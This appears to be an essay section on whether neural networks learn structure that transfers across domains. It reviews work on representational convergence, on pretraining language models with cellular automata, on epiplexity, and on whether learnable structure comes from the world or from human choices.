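If domains share more than simplicity, networks trained on different data might come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". One of its tests uses photographs with captions. For each pair, a researcher finds the ten other photographs that a vision model represents most similarly to the photograph, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the caption. The score is the share of pairs that appear in both lists.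 With 1,001 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as models became more capable.

Some measures of similarity between networks rise as the networks get larger, even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises the score expected by chance on measures that compare all the items at once. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs of layers to choose from, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

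Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the photographs and measuring how high the scores still were. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Networks still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can also hide real convergence when applied to the best match among all layers. For one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger models still agreed more, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

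Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between two networks' lists of nearest neighbours drops sharply in larger collections unless the lists grow too. This is partly because an item's nearest neighbours resemble it more closely in a larger collection. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest to a tabby cat may be other cats, but among a million they may all be tabbies lying on sofas. Two networks can agree about cats in general without agreeing on such fine distinctions, and high skill often depends on them.

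Researchers still disagree on how to interpret the convergence between networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence would not establish a single underlying reality, since networks might have learned the same spurious correlation.

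Even complete convergence on this test would provide little evidence about the localisation claim. A photograph and its caption describe the same scene, so agreement between them is like agreement between speech and text. A harder test would compare a chess network with a protein network, but there is no obvious way to pair chess positions with proteins.

### Training on automata before text

Automata offer another test, because their patterns share no subject matter with language or chess. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2 on one elementary rule each. They then froze each network's inner layers and trained only new input and output layers on two kinds of visual puzzle and on predicting moves in strong players' chess games. Networks trained on more complex rules generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted more of the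 moves correctly. Those trained on Class 4 rules did best at chess.

Networks trained on some class 3 rules, including Rules 105, 146 and 150, did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules are too chaotic to contain useful patterns. This is doubtful for Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory, and for Rule 105, which gives the opposite colours to Rule 150. Under both rules, changing any one of the three input cells always changes the result. Gradual training often has trouble with calculations like this, which may better explain why these networks did worse.

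In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained larger language models on automata before their main training. Each automaton was a 12-by-12 grid of cells with ten possible states, and its rule was a small random neural network. Every sequence followed a different rule, so a model could predict it well only by working out the rule from the earlier part.

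The models warmed up on 164 million tokens of automata data, then trained on text, maths or code. Their final perplexity, roughly the number of likely options for the next token, was mostly 4% to 6% lower than without the warm-up. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a sequence. The automata that helped most with code were simpler than those that helped most with text, so even this very general training worked best when researchers adapted it to the domain.

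These gains depended heavily on the comparison models' starting values. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments and found a 5.4% improvement from the warm-up. When they made the random starting values that represent each token 50 times smaller, the model without a warm-up improved by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer gave an advantage.

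Stern and colleagues also tried training models on the automata before training them on text. With a well-chosen starting point, this still helped models that saw only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but it made no difference with a billion. When the automata training counted against a fixed computing budget, it never reduced the final error on text. Reading the same 100 million tokens of text again was a better use of the budget. Models also lost their skill with automata soon after they switched to text.

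So a language model can learn something useful from automata, but it can also learn it from a modest amount of text. The most likely candidate is the ability Lee and colleagues propose, which is to work out a rule from examples and apply it. Like the habit of checking one's work, this ability is useful in almost every domain but doesn't supply the rule for any of them.

### Measuring what a learner can extract

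Data can be hard to predict because they are random or because they contain many patterns to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two for a learner with limited computing power. They look for a program P that gives a probability for each possible dataset and runs within a time limit T. The best program for the data X minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

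The length of the best program, in bits, is the *epiplexity* of the data. The other term is the number of bits still needed to specify the data exactly, which is the part that looks random to this learner. A string that repeats 01 endlessly scores low on both. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity and looks almost entirely random, even though a short program produces it.

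Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In a simple version of the method, they add up how much worse the network predicted each token during training than it would have after training. If the difference averages 2 bits per token over the first million tokens and is negligible afterwards, the network has learned about 2 million bits of structure.

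In one experiment, language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton after 48 steps. They learned Rule 15 quickly, made no progress on Rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily on Rule 54, a class 4 rule. This is close to the control that Wolfram's neural-network experiments lacked. But Rule 15 only gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so it is a much easier test than Rule 90 would be.

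Another experiment compared two ways of predicting Rule 54. One network predicted the final row directly, and another could first write out the rows in between. With limited computing power, the direct network did better, apparently by learning how the rule's moving structures travel and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it, and the epiplexity fell, probably because this network had learned the rule itself. A list of collisions is faster to use than a full simulation but takes more space to store. A generalist that relied on such shortcuts would need a new list for each rule.

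Finzi and colleagues also compared ordinary kinds of data. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, and small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs looked random. They suggest that these differences help explain why training on text improves performance in more domains than training on images.

However, they stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer, because epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether another task needs that structure. In their chess experiment, some models saw the final position before the moves that led to it, which forced them to learn more about the board. These models were better at judging who was winning, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

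### Structure in the world or in human interests

The strongest reason to doubt the inference is that people chose the domains. They wrote the text, photographed things that interested them, invented chess and kept records where they expected patterns. The success of general-purpose learning might therefore show that the things people are interested in have a lot of structure, while most of the world does not.

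Several of the explanations are compatible with this. Wolfram points out that people could invent words for all the detailed patterns of clouds but have never felt the need. Existing words seem sufficient partly because people made them for the things they wanted to discuss. He also notes that when people say a network generalises well, they tend to mean that it generalises as a person would. Poggio and colleagues, quoted in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, conjecture that compositionality comes from the wiring of the human cortex. If so, deep networks may suit the problems people pose because brains have a similar design.

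Weather and genomes are harder to explain this way, because people created neither. GraphCast learned from 39 years of global weather records. In 2023, DeepMind reported that GraphCast's forecasts for up to ten days ahead beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about 9 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. It can often tell harmful mutations from harmless ones without having been trained on medical diagnoses. Another example is the microwave radiation from the early universe, where a trillion measurements depend largely on about ten numbers.

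So at least some of the structure is in the world. But people decided what to measure and at what scale. GraphCast's records describe the air in grid squares about 28 kilometres wide and leave out individual gusts, much like a coarse-grained description of an automaton. A physical model also supplied some of the data, to fill the gaps between observations. Genomes were selected differently, by evolution, which mostly removed the sequences that did not work. These examples don't show that most natural processes are learnable at most scales.

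Useful shortcuts were much less common among all 256 elementary automata, which are closer to an unselected sample because nobody left out the difficult rules.

The objection weakens claims about the world more than it weakens the idea of a single AI system. A system that had learned all the structure in human interests would be competent at nearly everything people now want done. It might struggle if people became interested in something very different, such as the exact path of every gust of wind.

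### From a common bias to particular shortcuts

The microphone example shows that domains can have a lot in common without sharing any shortcuts. Low order, locality and symmetry reduce the description of a recording from 501,501 numbers, or infinitely many, to three. The same assumptions could help with sounds from many sources, but the three values may differ between a violin and a waterfall, so a learner has to find them separately for each.

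After making every general assumption that helps, a learner may still have millions of such values to find for chess or proteins. The explanations based on physics, compositional sparsity and simplicity give no reason to think the values for chess would help with proteins. A shared bias also helps specialists as much as it helps a generalist.

Epiplexity could measure how much structure two domains share. Suppose a network absorbs 100 million bits of structure from protein data when trained from scratch, but only 95 million when it has already learned from text. Text would then have supplied about 5% of the structure it needed for proteins. Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity that accounts for earlier knowledge, but they leave its use in choosing further training data for later work. Measuring it for many pairs of domains would show how far the localisation claim is true,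 at least for the networks tested.
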